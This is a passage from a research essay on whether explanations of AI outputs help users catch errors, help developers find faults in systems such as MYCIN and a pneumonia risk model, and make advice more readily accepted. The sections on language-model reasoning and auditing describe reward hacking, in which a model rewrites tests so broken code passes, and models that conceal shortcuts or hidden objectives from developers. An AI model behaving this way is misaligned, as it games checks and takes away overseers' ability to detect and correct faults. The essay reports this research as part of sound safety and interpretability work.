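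People take a system's accuracy into account, but only weakly. In an experiment by Yin and colleagues (2019), which Buijsman also describes, people agreed with a system 81% of the time when told it was 95% accurate, and 75% of the time when told it was 60% accurate. Even when feedback showed an accuracy of only 55%, they still agreed about 75% of the time.

*Falling Asleep at the Wheel* (Dell'Acqua, 2022) found that a more accurate system can even lead to worse decisions. Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to each review 44 job applications and decide whom to interview, based only on mathematical ability. He built the applications from an international survey of adult skills, so he knew each candidate's score. He randomly gave the recruiters advice that was perfect, about 85% accurate or about 75% accurate, or no advice, and told them how accurate it was. They practised on 12 applications,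 with feedback, and then judged the 32 that counted towards a bonus.

Recruiters with the 85% system were less accurate than those with the 75% system. They spent less time and effort on the applications and were more likely to accept the recommendation automatically. The result came mainly from the more experienced recruiters, who could improve on the weaker system's advice. Experience was a disadvantage with the better systems, especially the perfect one, where every override was a mistake.

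Dell'Acqua explains the result with a model in which checking takes effort. In a simplified version, a right decision is worth a dollar to the recruiter, and a check takes 20 cents' worth of effort and always finds the right answer. If the system is 75% accurate, accepting its advice unchecked loses 25 cents on average, so the recruiter checks, and every decision is right. If the system is 85% accurate, the average loss is only 15 cents, so the recruiter stops checking, and 15% of the decisions are wrong. The recruiter acts sensibly in both cases, but the employer gets worse decisions with the more accurate system. Real checks miss some mistakes, so the effect would be less extreme in practice.

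Training people to use a system may not solve the problem. Buijsman reports a study of management consultants who used the language model GPT-4 on business problems for which it lacked some of the relevant information. Consultants with no training in using the model gave answers 16% worse than those of unaided colleagues, and consultants with a little training gave answers 29% worse. Buijsman thinks the trained consultants probably copied the model's output more readily.

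### Explanations that make advice more convincing

None of these results depended on explanations, so they don't show whether a good explanation would have helped. Buijsman has a low opinion of feature-importance scores because, in four studies, those scores or counterfactuals did little or nothing to improve people's decisions.

Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, recorded how 283 people used importance scores. The participants read data on 15 university students, such as their grades and debts, and predicted which would drop out. They then saw an AI system's predictions, which were right about 73% of the time, and could change their answers. One group saw only the predictions. The others also saw which data had mattered most to each prediction, shown as coloured highlighting, a bar chart or a written text.

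Participants' accuracy rose from 65.5% before the advice to 72.3% after it, slightly below what they would have scored by accepting every prediction. When the system disagreed with a participant, the odds of switching to its answer were 6.5 times as high with the text as with no explanation, and 4.9 times as high with the bar chart. These estimates are very uncertain, and the researchers tested the texts and charts in a later round with a different model. But the texts did not seem to help people decide when to switch. Among readers with no experience of AI, 76.7% switched when the system was right and they were wrong, and 73.3% switched when they were right and the system was wrong. Readers with some experience were better at telling these cases apart, with 51.1% switching in the first case and 36.9% in the second.

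To test attention, Spillner and colleagues hid an instruction to choose the wrong answer in one of the explanations, and 87% of participants did not follow it. The case was easy and the system had agreed with everyone's first answer, so people had little reason to read on. Throughout the study, they spent only about half as long on their final decision when the system agreed with them. But a system also agrees with a person when both make the same mistake, so people are least likely to read an explanation when it could expose a shared error.

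Showing people similar past cases can have the same mixed effect. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), people who saw such examples were more likely than people who saw feature-based explanations to correct a wrong first answer when the AI's advice was right, by somewhere between 0.3% and 32.9%. But they were less likely than people who saw no explanation to keep a right first answer when the advice was wrong, by somewhere between 1.0% and 24.6%.

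In an experiment, *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) tested written explanations of advice from an AI system that combines several kinds of data. The explanations increased appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points when the system gave a single combined verdict and by 3.8 points when it broke the verdict down. But people overrode 40.0% of the wrong advice without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference small enough to be chance. The improvement therefore came from people following right advice more often, with no sign that they got better at spotting wrong advice.

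### Explanations from language models

Language models can write a fluent argument for almost any answer, including a wrong one. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) tested how such arguments affect people who could not easily check the answer themselves. Each of the 125 participants, all high-school graduates, received eight difficult problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry from an Indian engineering entrance exam. The model had answered four of the eight correctly. The participants, 25 in each condition, judged whether each answer was right and earned 25 cents for each correct judgement.

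| What people saw with the answer | Right answers accepted (f) | Wrong answers rejected (c) | Judgements that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 45.8% | 53.8% |
| An argument that the answer was right | 74.0% | 42.0% | 58.3% |
| The model's full written reasoning | 75.0% | 46.0% | 60.4% |
| A summary of that reasoning | 66.0% | 49.0% | 56.2% |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 67.7% | 53.1% | 60.4% |

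The one-sided argument and the full reasoning mainly made people accept more answers. Only the arguments for and against produced a sizeable rise in both columns. But each condition had only about 100 judgements of wrong answers, so the increase from 45.8% to 53.1% could easily be due to chance.

Palod and colleagues' figures suggest that the explanations they tested did little to help people recognise wrong answers, and that the one-sided argument may have made people slightly worse at it. They conclude instead that the model's reasoning and one-sided arguments increase "false trust", their term for the share of accepted answers that are wrong. But false trust was highest, at 47.3%, among people who saw only the answer. It was 43.9% with the one-sided argument, 41.9% with the full reasoning and 40.9% with arguments on both sides. People who saw the full reasoning also rejected wrong answers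 at almost the same rate as those who saw only the answer.

People's impressions of the explanations were a poor guide to whether they would judge the answers correctly. They rated the one-sided argument helpful for understanding how the AI reached its answer in 83.0% of cases, more than any other kind of explanation, although another model had written it after the answer was produced. They rated the full reasoning helpful in only 56.5% of cases. When they found it helpful, they accepted 86.7% of the answers, but only 55.8% of their judgements were correct.

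The best kind of explanation also depends on how accurate the system is. In this experiment half the answers were wrong, so catching errors counted for as much as accepting right answers. If f and c stayed the same with a 90% accurate system, users' accuracy would be 70.8% with the one-sided argument and 66.2% with the two-sided one. People would probably trust a more accurate system more, so these figures are not forecasts. But they show that an explanation can score best in a test with many errors because it makes people sceptical, and then do harm when nearly all the advice is right.

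### Making an answer cheaper to check

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, suspected that earlier explanations had failed to reduce overreliance because checking them took as much effort as doing the task. In one experiment they discuss, people answered questions about a passage, and reading the AI's explanation took about as long as reading the passage. In another, people estimated the calories in a photographed meal, and the AI's explanation listed the calories in each ingredient, which were as hard to judge as the total.

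In five studies, 731 people had to find the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI. In the first study, explanations made people less likely to accept the AI's wrong answers when the maze was harder, but made no difference when it was easy. Two further studies found a larger reduction in over-reliance when the explanation was easier to follow. In the fourth, people relied less on wrong answers when a correct answer earned them more money. In the last, people placed a higher monetary value on explanations when the maze was harder or the explanation was easier to understand.

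This fits well with Dell'Acqua's model. A person has reason to check an answer if

cost of checking < (1 − a) × value of a right decision

In the earlier example, the recruiter with the 85% accurate system stopped checking because each check cost 20 cents and saved only 15 on average. Checking would be worthwhile again if an explanation cut the cost to ten cents, or if a right decision were worth twice as much. But if the system were 99% accurate, a check would save only one cent on average, so even a ten-cent check would not be worthwhile. Explanations may therefore do least to keep people alert where the system seldom fails, unless a mistake is very costly or checking takes almost no effort.

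The inequality also accounts for the difference between easy and hard mazes. In an easy maze, people can readily find the exit themselves, so an explanation saves them almost no effort. In a hard one, verifying the AI's answer without an explanation takes a long search, but following a suggested route to see whether it works is quick.

Buijsman cites another study with a similar result, by de Jong and colleagues (2025). He also describes an experiment by Spatola (2024) in which people solved reasoning puzzles with a chatbot. People who got only its answers relied on it more than people who also got explanations, and kept relying on it just as much after its accuracy fell. By contrast, Spillner and colleagues' texts made people more willing to follow the system. One possible reason is that readers can test the steps of an argument about a puzzle, whereas a list of the data that influenced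 a prediction gives them no argument to test.

Designers can also get people to think harder without improving the explanation, for instance by making them wait before they see it. Vasconcelos and colleagues report that in an earlier experiment, such measures reduced over-reliance (raising c in the formula) but also made people follow less of the right advice (lowering f). This combination helps only if the system makes enough mistakes.

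### Sleep scorers and radiologists

Most of these experiments used volunteers on unfamiliar tasks. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (Kraft, Theissler and colleagues, 2025) tested explanations on eight professional sleep scorers doing their usual work. Sleep scorers go through overnight recordings of brain activity, breathing and other signals and mark arousals, which are brief disruptions of sleep. Doctors use the number of arousals per hour to diagnose conditions such as sleep apnoea.

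An AI system proposed places where an arousal might have begun. For two of the recordings, the scorers saw its proposals from the start. For another two, they first marked the arousals by hand and then used the proposals to review their work. One recording in each pair came with explanations, which showed the system's confidence at each moment, the confidence threshold for proposing an arousal, and the parts of the signals that had influenced the system most.

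Kraft and colleagues report that explanations at the review stage improved performance by about 30% compared with unexplained proposals. They measured performance by dividing the scorers' F1 score by the AI's own F1 score on the same recording. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missed and false arousals. The ratio was 0.90 with explanations and 0.69 without, but the scorers' actual F1 scores were closer together, at 0.59 and 0.52. More seriously, every scorer reviewed the explained proposals on one patient's recording and the unexplained proposals on another's, so differences between the patients could explain some or all of the gap. When the scorers had the system's help from the start, explanations made no significant difference. They also had no significant effect on the accuracy of the total number of arousals.

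How much the AI helped also depended on who decided what counted as an arousal. The table gives the average F1 scores from the review stage, with the explained and unexplained recordings combined.

| Standard | Scorers alone | Scorers with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Markings from the clinic whose data trained the AI | 0.42 | 0.56 | 0.70 |
| Consensus of the eight scorers and the clinic | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.51 |

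The AI's proposals moved the scorers closer to the clinic's way of marking arousals, but no closer to the consensus of their profession. By the consensus standard, they found 84% of the arousals with the AI's help instead of 69%, but only 44% of their marks were correct instead of 51%. Of the AI's 210 proposals, 137 were false by this standard. One scorer accepted so many of them that they made about three false marks for every real one. The scorers generally added more marks with explanations than without them. Kraft and colleagues conclude that, on average, the scorers could not reliably tell the AI's correct proposals from its incorrect ones.

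The study had only eight scorers and four recordings, so it could have missed a modest benefit. Its explanations also did little to reduce the work of checking. A scorer who learns that a stretch of the breathing signal influenced the AI still has to examine the brain activity to decide whether an arousal occurred.

Kraft and colleagues cite a more encouraging study from radiology, by Prinster and colleagues (2024), in which radiologists were more accurate with explanations based on features of the particular image than with explanations based on typical examples. This may be because a radiologist can look at a feature of the image straight away. Kraft and colleagues also cite a study by Gaube and colleagues (2023) in which less experienced clinicians gained most from explanations and experienced ones did not gain significantly, as one would expect if experts can already check an answer quickly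 without help.

### A team that beat its AI

People and AI systems can do better together than either does alone. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) organised quiz tournaments in which 23 experienced players formed nine teams and chose partners from 16 AI systems. In the part of the game that tested advice, a team first agreed on its own answer. It then saw its two AI partners' answers, each with a confidence score and an explanation, and gave a final answer. Over 1,440 such decisions, the teams' first answers were right 42.8% of the time, a randomly chosen AI partner's answers 59.4%, and the teams' final answers 81.7%. A team that always picked the right AI answer when there was one would have scored 77.6%.

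Explanations were probably not the main reason. The question writers had looked for questions on which people and AI have different weaknesses, so the players and their AI partners shared relatively few errors. According to an observer who watched the recordings, players who revised an answer relied on agreement between the AI systems in 54.8% of cases, on their own knowledge in 35.0%, and on an explanation in only 4.4%. The teams also got better as they played at picking the right AI partner when the partners disagreed, and their success rate rose from 27.1% to 75.0%.

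Some explanations do seem to have helped. Teams were 12% more likely to abandon a wrong answer for a right one when the explanation cited specific clues from the question. However, the researchers did not assign explanations at random, and an AI system that can cite a clue may be more likely to be right. Other features misled players, who tended to trust explanations that contained quotations or used words similar to the question's, although coherent reasoning was a better sign that an answer was right.

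Agreement could mislead them too. When a team and one of its AI partners gave the same wrong answer, the team failed to adopt the other partner's correct answer 64.5% of the time. A doctor whose first impression matches a system's wrong diagnosis may be just as hard to persuade.

The AI systems in the tournaments ran on models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and much stronger models have since appeared. By the formula, a more accurate AI would leave the players less room to improve on its answers and make each unnecessary override more harmful. The result shows that a team can outperform its AI, but a team might not do so with a current model.

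### Checking an answer or understanding the system

The experiments suggest that an explanation helps people catch mistakes when it makes an answer easier to check than to work out. Importance scores showed Spillner and colleagues' participants which data had influenced a prediction, but the participants could not use them to verify that a student would drop out. Palod and colleagues chose problems that most of their participants could not solve, and reading the model's full reasoning did not help the participants reject wrong answers. In the mazes, where people could test the answer, explanations reduced over-reliance.

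*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) offers some indirect support. People who felt more inclined to rely on the AI used its explanations more, while those less inclined used the underlying evidence more. The correlations were fairly small and do not show which came first, but they are a reason to distinguish explanations meant to win the user's agreement from those that give the user something to inspect.

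The maze studies are the strongest evidence for this hypothesis, because the researchers varied how much effort it took to check the answer directly. They are also an unusually favourable case for explanations, since a route that reaches the exit proves that the answer is right. The reasons for a diagnosis rarely prove it. A doctor can confirm in a textbook that steroids leave a patient open to infection by *E. coli* and still not know whether *E. coli* caused this patient's meningitis. An explanation can expose a faulty step, as it would have with INTERNIST's mistake about the cause of a patient's low potassium, but a diagnosis can still be wrong when the doctor finds no faulty step.

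Researchers also risk circular reasoning if they judge an explanation easy to check only after seeing that it helped. To avoid this, they could time one group solving cases unaided and another checking explained answers. They could then predict which explanations will increase c and test the predictions on a third group. The hypothesis would be doubtful if people accepted just as many wrong answers even with explanations that greatly reduced checking time.

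Buijsman blames the null results on explanations that gave people no real understanding of the system. He points out that people who saw these explanations were no better at predicting what the system would do with new inputs. Predicting outputs tests understanding separately from whether decisions improved, so an experiment would count against his view if it found that an explanation made people much better at such predictions but no better at catching errors.

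Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues (2021) found a similar result when they had people estimate apartment prices with the help of a model. People who could see the workings of a simple model predicted its outputs better than others did, but were worse at correcting its large mistakes. Kraft and colleagues cite this study as evidence that explanations can hinder error detection. Vasconcelos and colleagues also cite work in which even explanations written by people seemed to increase reliance on both right and wrong answers. Buijsman could object that explanations written by people don't show how the system reached its answer, but this objection doesn't apply to the apartment model, whose workings were visible.

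The successful experiments don't clearly support him either. He cites the maze studies as evidence that better explanations improve reliance, but the AI in those studies was simulated, so it had no reasoning for anyone to understand. People rejected its wrong answers because they could check them against the maze. A user deciding whether to accept a particular answer may therefore benefit more from evidence they can check than from an accurate account of how the system works.

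## Whether explanations help developers find and repair faults

A user can sometimes check an answer without knowing how the system reached it, but developers who know that an answer is wrong have to find the cause, or the system will repeat the mistake. Gorry, who was working on a kidney-disease program at MIT, argued in 1973 that medical experts could improve such a program directly only if it identified the steps and facts behind its conclusions. According to *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, his paper greatly influenced MYCIN's builders. Davis's program TEIRESIAS soon let experts correct a program directly.

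### Tracing a wrong conclusion in MYCIN

*Interactive Transfer of Expertise* (Davis, 1979) includes a complete repair session. In it, MYCIN concludes that a patient's blood infection is due to *E. coli* or *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*. The expert objects that *Pseudomonas* should not be on the list and that two other bacteria, *Klebsiella pneumoniae* and a kind of *Proteus*, are missing.

TEIRESIAS starts with the entry that should not be there and displays the rule behind it, Rule 184. This rule gives weak evidence (0.3) for *Pseudomonas* if the organism's category is unknown and it is gram-negative, rod-shaped and able to grow with or without oxygen. The expert approves the rule but objects that its first condition should have failed, because MYCIN should have worked out that the organism belongs to the Enterobacteriaceae. TEIRESIAS then displays two rules that could have established this and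 marks the condition that stopped each one. One of the rules applies only to infections caught in hospital. The expert answers that both rules are correct and that neither should have applied to this patient, so a rule must be missing.

The expert types a new rule in English: if the patient has a primary bacteraemia (the type of blood infection in this case) and the sample came from a normally sterile part of the body, there is strong evidence (0.8) for the Enterobacteriaceae. TEIRESIAS misreads the two conditions as four, and the expert corrects the error. The program also compares the rule with existing ones and finds that similar rules usually include where the organism entered the body. It offers to add a condition that the organism came from the gut, as it did in this patient, and the expert agrees.

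TEIRESIAS then reruns the case with the answers it saved from the first consultation. This time MYCIN lists *E. coli*, *Klebsiella* and *Proteus*. The single new rule has corrected all three errors. Now that MYCIN has a value for the category, Rule 184 no longer applies, and another rule can use the category to add the two missing organisms.

An expert can find the fault behind a wrong MYCIN conclusion because the program's trace shows the actual steps that produced it. MYCIN reaches a conclusion only by applying a rule to facts, so if the conclusion is wrong, either the rule is wrong or a fact is wrong or missing. Each fact came from the user or from an earlier rule, which the expert can check in the same way. This search leads to a bad rule, a missing rule or a mistaken answer from the user. If the expert finds none of these and still rejects the conclusion, the fault must be in the part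 of the program that applies the rules. A heat map doesn't allow this elimination because it may leave out the cause.

The demonstration was an easy test. Davis created the fault by deleting one rule, chosen to show as many of the program's abilities as possible, and the session's records list him as the author of the replacement. He thought the method suited the later stages of building a system, when only a few rules are missing. *Knowledge Engineering*, another chapter by MYCIN's builders, calls the experiment highly successful but reports that the infectious disease specialists on the project never used the whole of TEIRESIAS routinely. Usually, an expert told a programmer what to change, and the programmer made the change and reran old cases.

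Rerunning old cases matters because a repair can fix one case and damage others. The new rule in Davis's session has no condition on the organism's gram stain or shape, so it would also apply to enterococcus, a round, gram-positive gut bacterium that can infect the blood, and would count as strong evidence that it belongs to a family of gram-negative rods. Rerunning that session's case could not reveal this, because the patient had a different organism. MYCIN's builders therefore kept a library of test cases, which they could run overnight, and recorded how each set of changes had altered the program's advice. Some experts also needed to see similar rules to decide how strong a new one should be, although the builders had assumed that an expert could write a rule without looking at the others.

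### A model that learned asthma was protective

Experts wrote MYCIN's rules, so a false rule was an expert's mistake. But a model that learns from hospital records can describe them correctly and still be dangerous to use, like the pneumonia model that London mentions.

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a project from the mid-1990s that used machine learning to predict which pneumonia patients would die. The researchers hoped that hospitals could admit the high-risk patients and treat the rest as outpatients. Neural networks were the most accurate models. On one set of records, they had an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler method that adds up weighted factors. AUC is the probability that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to one who survived, so guessing scores 0.5.

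The researchers also trained a less accurate system that learned readable rules. According to *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, one of these rules was that a history of asthma lowers a patient's chance of dying from pneumonia. The doctors on the project considered asthma a serious risk, but they told the researchers that the pattern was probably real, because hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care. A hospital that used the system to decide whom to admit might have sent these patients home without the care that had lowered their risk.

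The neural networks had almost certainly learned the same pattern, that asthma lowered the risk. The researchers knew how to correct this, for example by removing asthma from the data and retraining, but they rejected the networks because they could not tell what else needed correcting. If pregnant women had also received extra care, a network might have rated pregnancy as protective without anyone noticing. The project used logistic regression instead. That model had learned the asthma pattern too, but the researchers could fix it by changing one weight.

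Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to the records of 14,199 of these patients with a model they had designed to be both accurate and readable. It has a separate score for each of 46 items, such as age, and for ten pairs of items, and it adds them up:

risk score = baseline + score for age + score for asthma + … + score for age and cancer together + …

probability of death = 1 / (1 + e^(−risk score))

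Each score appears as a graph that a doctor can inspect and redraw. Suppose a patient's total is −2.2, which means a 10% risk of death, and asthma contributes −0.4 of that (an invented figure). If the doctor deletes the asthma score, the total becomes −1.8 and the risk 14%. If the doctor redraws the graph so that asthma adds 0.4, the total becomes −1.4 and the risk 20%. Neither edit changes the rest of the model.

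The readable model's AUC was 0.857, the highest of the five methods compared, and logistic regression's was 0.843. The old neural networks had scored about 0.02 higher than logistic regression on these records, so choosing the readable model sacrificed almost no accuracy.

The graphs also revealed patterns that the original project had missed:

| What the model had learned | Likely reason, according to Caruana and colleagues |
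|---|---|
| Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain lower the risk | These patients may receive earlier and more aggressive care, as with asthma |
| Patients with no result for urea in the blood are at lower risk | Doctors tend not to order the test for people who seem healthy |
| Risk does not vary between heart rates of 40 and 120 | The records contain no rates in this range, apparently because staff entered normal rates as 0 |
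| Risk jumps at age 67 | Perhaps retirement, which may change people's activity and health insurance |

Nobody had to suspect any of these beforehand. A doctor or developer only had to look at the graph and find it odd.

Deciding what the corrected graph should look like is harder. If hospitals treated nearly all the asthmatic patients intensively, the records contain little evidence of how many would have died without that care, so the new score is a medical judgement. The corrected model would probably appear less accurate when tested on other patients from the same records, because those with asthma also received extra care. Developers could instead remove asthma from the data and retrain, but Caruana and colleagues warn that removing an item changes the graphs for related items, so the apparent benefit of asthma might reappear under wheezing or chronic lung disease.

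### London's reply

London denies that the model was biased. If its purpose was to predict who would die given the usual hospital care, its prediction for asthmatic patients was correct. The mistake would have been to use that prediction to decide who needed care. Treatment affected every patient's outcome, so the problem was not confined to asthma. For London, the case shows that developers should work out which decisions their data can support, test the system on those decisions and restrict it to them, none of which requires a readable model. He adds that with more detail in the records about each patient's treatment, even a simple system would have learned that asthma is dangerous without intensive care. That would be true only if the records included enough asthmatic patients who had not received intensive care.

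Caruana (2022) comes close to London's main point, saying that the model is good for health insurers but needs repair before anyone uses it to choose treatments.

London is right about the source of the danger, and his argument also implies that developers can miss faults when they repair a model by reading it. The model rates cancer as increasing the risk of death, which is what doctors expect, so nobody would think to correct it. But if hospitals also gave cancer patients extra care, their risk without that care would be even higher than the graph indicates. Readers may not notice that a graph isn't steep enough, though they notice when it slopes the wrong way. Correcting the asthma graph therefore doesn't make the model a guide to who needs treatment, because the model is still based on who died under treatment.

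His remedy, though, might have revealed the problem much later. The doctors could explain the asthma pattern once they saw it, but the question came up only because the rule was printed. A test on stored records would have missed the problem, because a model that predicted five deaths among 100 asthmatic patients would have passed if five of them had died. The prospective trial that London recommends could have exposed the danger, but perhaps only after some asthmatic patients had gone home without the care they needed, whereas reading the rule put nobody at risk.

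A developer could also have found the pattern in the neural networks, by changing asthma from "no" to "yes" in each patient's record and watching the predicted risk fall. Testing all 46 items this way takes little computing, and so does testing all 1,035 pairs. A doctor would still have to check the results for anything absurd, much as with the graphs. Some patterns might appear only with three items together, and there are 15,180 sets of three. The researchers' worry about unknown faults was reasonable, but they could have searched for such faults even in an opaque model.

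### Irrelevant cues in images

This search is much harder with images, because a single pixel means little. Suppose developers train a model to detect pneumonia on X-rays from two hospitals. At the first, 400 of 500 patients have pneumonia, and every image has a metal tag in the corner. At the second, 50 of 500 patients have it, and no image has a tag. A model that relies only on the tag will get 850 of the 1,000 images right. The table shows how developers could find this fault from the model's answers alone.

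| Test | Result | What the developers need |
|---|---|---|
| Check each hospital separately | The model diagnoses pneumonia in everyone at the first hospital and no one at the second | A record of where each image came from |
| Try a third hospital, with no tags, where 20% of patients have pneumonia | The model is 80% accurate but misses every case | New images with reliable diagnoses |
| Add the tag to images that lack it | Every answer changes to pneumonia | A suspicion that the tag matters |

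At the third hospital, accuracy falls by only five points, so developers who looked only at accuracy might think the model had done reasonably well. From the number of missed cases, they could tell that something was badly wrong, but not what. Adding the tag identifies the cause, but someone has to think of trying it. An explanation would be useful if it gave the developers that idea.

In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested whether explanations help developers find faults in a model. They planted irrelevant cues in sets of training images and confirmed that the resulting models relied on them. They tried three kinds of post hoc explanation. Feature attribution produces heat maps. Concept activation tests whether a model's internal activity responds to a particular concept, such as stripes. Training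 point ranking lists the training images that most affected an answer.

None of the explanation methods worked well when the person using them did not know which cue to look for, especially when the cue was hard to see, such as a blurred background. This is not surprising for heat maps, which can highlight the background but can't show that the blur is what matters. Concept activation normally requires a developer to supply examples of a concept before testing for it, so a developer who doesn't suspect blur won't test for it.

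Adebayo and colleagues also found that feature attribution could make a model appear to rely on an irrelevant cue when it did not. These false alarms can waste a lot of effort. Suppose ten of 100 models rely on such a cue, and heat maps flag six of those ten and 27 of the other 90. Only six of the 33 alarms would be correct. Developers could check each alarm by altering the images, but only if the map showed a definite cue to alter.

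*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) is more optimistic. It proposes a way to compare all types of post hoc explanation on this task and argues that some may detect unknown cues. But even if explanations of a faulty model differ measurably from those of a sound one, a developer may not see the difference, particularly when looking at only one model. For now, Adebayo and colleagues' result is a good reason not to treat an unremarkable heat map as evidence that a model is sound.

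### A language model's written reasoning

Developers of language models can read the reasoning a model writes before it answers. Suppose a model is asked to fix a program and instead rewrites the test so that the broken program passes. If its reasoning includes the plan to change the test, developers learn that it took a shortcut and how. They call this kind of shortcut reward hacking, because the model gets a high score in training without doing the task.

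A model's written reasoning resembles MYCIN's trace, but training can change what a model writes without changing what it does. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes how Google accidentally penalized a model's written reasoning for shortcuts. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Over a small training run that was not part of any production model, words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while solution features associated with shortcuts became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

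In a similar run where the grading process no longer had access to the reasoning, the model mentioned shortcuts about as often at the end as at the beginning. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the change, though it compares only two runs.

A developer who counted suspicious words would have thought that the penalty was working, when shortcuts had probably become more common. The written reasoning was still useful for finding shortcuts, because 63.6% of them appeared in it even at the end of the run, down from 88.8%. But reasoning that mentioned no shortcut had become weaker evidence that the model had not taken one.

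Developers could remove Rule 184 from an honest MYCIN trace only by stopping the program from using the rule. A language model can keep taking a shortcut after it stops writing about it, so penalising mentions of the shortcut can destroy the evidence that developers need for a repair. Google gives this as a reason not to penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. Developers can instead change the task so that the shortcut no longer earns a high mark.

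Written reasoning may become less useful for other reasons. Cheng reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro is better than any current model at controlling what it writes in its reasoning, and that nobody knew this when Google released it because the relevant test did not yet exist. A model with this ability could leave out the steps developers want to see. Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026) relays a press report that OpenAI's Astra model would use a technique called recurrent depth, which lets it do some of its reasoning outside the usual sequence of steps. Developers will learn less from the text as a model does more of its reasoning this way.

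### Reading and editing the network itself

Researchers can also look for faults in a network's internal activity, regardless of what the model writes. This is difficult because a single unit often responds to many unrelated things. A common solution is to train a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to break the activity down into many "features". Only a few features are active at any moment, and many respond to something a person can name, such as a mention of a woman.

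Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, used such features to make a repair much like the correction of the asthma graph. They trained a classifier to tell professors from nurses by their biographies, using data in which all the professors were men and all the nurses were women. The classifier mostly learned to detect gender, and it was right only about 62% of the time on biographies in which gender and profession were unrelated. The researchers inspected the features that most affected its answers and switched off those they judged irrelevant to the profession. Accuracy on those biographies rose to about 88%, and to about 93% after further training on the original data.

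They did this without any biographies of female professors or male nurses, which developers would normally need to correct the fault. But they had planted the fault themselves and knew to look for gender. Adebayo and colleagues' results suggest that finding an unknown fault would be much harder.

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), by Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, reports a better test of whether explanations help developers find faults. The researchers trained a language model to exploit known flaws in the system that grades such models, and to conceal that it was doing so. They then asked four teams, who did not know about this training, to find out what was wrong with the model. Three teams succeeded. The team that failed could only ask the model questions and read its answers.

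The successful teams could examine the network's internal activity, and sparse autoencoders helped some of them find the hidden objective. They could also search the training data, which contained strong clues. The contest is therefore a good reason for developers to let auditors examine more than a model's answers, but it doesn't show how much of the teams' success came from examining the internal activity.

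## Whether people accept advice more readily when it is explained

Developers and auditors examine a system as part of their job, but a doctor who finds it unconvincing can ignore it. MYCIN's builders expected explanations to overcome doctors' reluctance to use such systems. According to *Human Engineering of Medical Expert Systems*, a chapter in their later book on the project, they were convinced that doctors had rejected earlier, statistical advice programs largely because those programs could not explain their advice.

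Accepting a system can mean adopting it or following a particular piece of its advice. A hospital might adopt a program whose recommendations its doctors often reject. The history of the early expert systems is mainly evidence about adoption, while most experiments measure whether people follow the advice.

### What physicians asked for

In August 1980, Stanford held a two-day course on AI in medicine for local physicians, and the MYCIN group used the occasion to ask what doctors wanted from a computer consultant. *An Analysis of Physicians’ Attitudes* (Teach and Shortliffe, 1981) reports the answers of 146 physicians, 85 of whom had registered for the course. The physicians rated 15 statements about what such a system should do, from −2 (strongly disagree) to +2 (strongly agree). The table gives eight of the statements.

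| The system should... | Average rating | Rank |
|---|---|---|
| Explain its diagnostic and treatment decisions | 1.42 | 1 |
| Be available at any time and place | 1.14 | 2 |
| Display common sense | 0.75 | 6 |
| Simulate physicians' thought processes | 0.64 | 7 |
| Demand little effort to learn or use | 0.35 | 9 |
| Never make an error in planning treatment | −0.25 | 13 |
| Never make an incorrect diagnosis | −0.45 | 14 |
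| Become the standard for acceptable practice | −0.80 | 15 |

Teach and Shortliffe concluded that physicians would accept a system that "functions at the same level as a human expert", provided it could also explain itself, seemed sensible, was easy to use and had knowledge that was easy to update. They thought physicians would reject a system that gave advice dogmatically, however accurate it was.

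The ratings show that these physicians would tolerate some mistakes, but not that they valued explanation above accuracy, because the statements about accuracy were about perfection. A doctor could disagree with "never make an incorrect diagnosis" because every consultant is sometimes wrong, and still insist on a system as accurate as a specialist. None of the 15 statements was about that standard, or about whether the doctor would turn down an accurate system that gave no reasons.

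The sample was also narrow. All the physicians had some connection with the Stanford area, most had chosen to attend a course on these systems, and only 41% of the 149 in the comparison group returned the questionnaire. Teach and Shortliffe saw no reason to expect very different results nationwide, though they admitted in a footnote that they could not generalise with certainty. The wish for explanations was probably real, because different kinds of physician made much the same demands, and the order of the demands stayed the same among those who answered again after the course.

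But doctors can agree on a questionnaire that a system should explain itself without having to find time to use it, as they would in a clinic. These physicians ranked low effort only ninth. Of 17 possible effects of computer consultants, they thought the least likely was that the systems would make less efficient use of their time. MYCIN's builders had already decided, from experience with their program, that time was a serious obstacle.

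### Why MYCIN stayed in the laboratory

MYCIN had matched Stanford's specialists in a blinded test, and it could answer WHY and HOW questions about its reasoning. Its builders had intended to try it on hospital wards, which would have taken little extra work. They never did, because they expected doctors to find it unacceptable for what *Human Engineering of Medical Expert Systems* calls "mundane reasons".

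A physician who wanted MYCIN's advice about an antibiotic would have had to find a free terminal, log on and type answers to 50 or 60 questions. Many of the answers were laboratory results that other computers at Stanford already held. MYCIN ran on a shared research machine, and a consultation could take 30 minutes to an hour when the machine was busy. The builders doubted that physicians would go to this trouble, partly because most seemed satisfied with how they already chose antibiotics.

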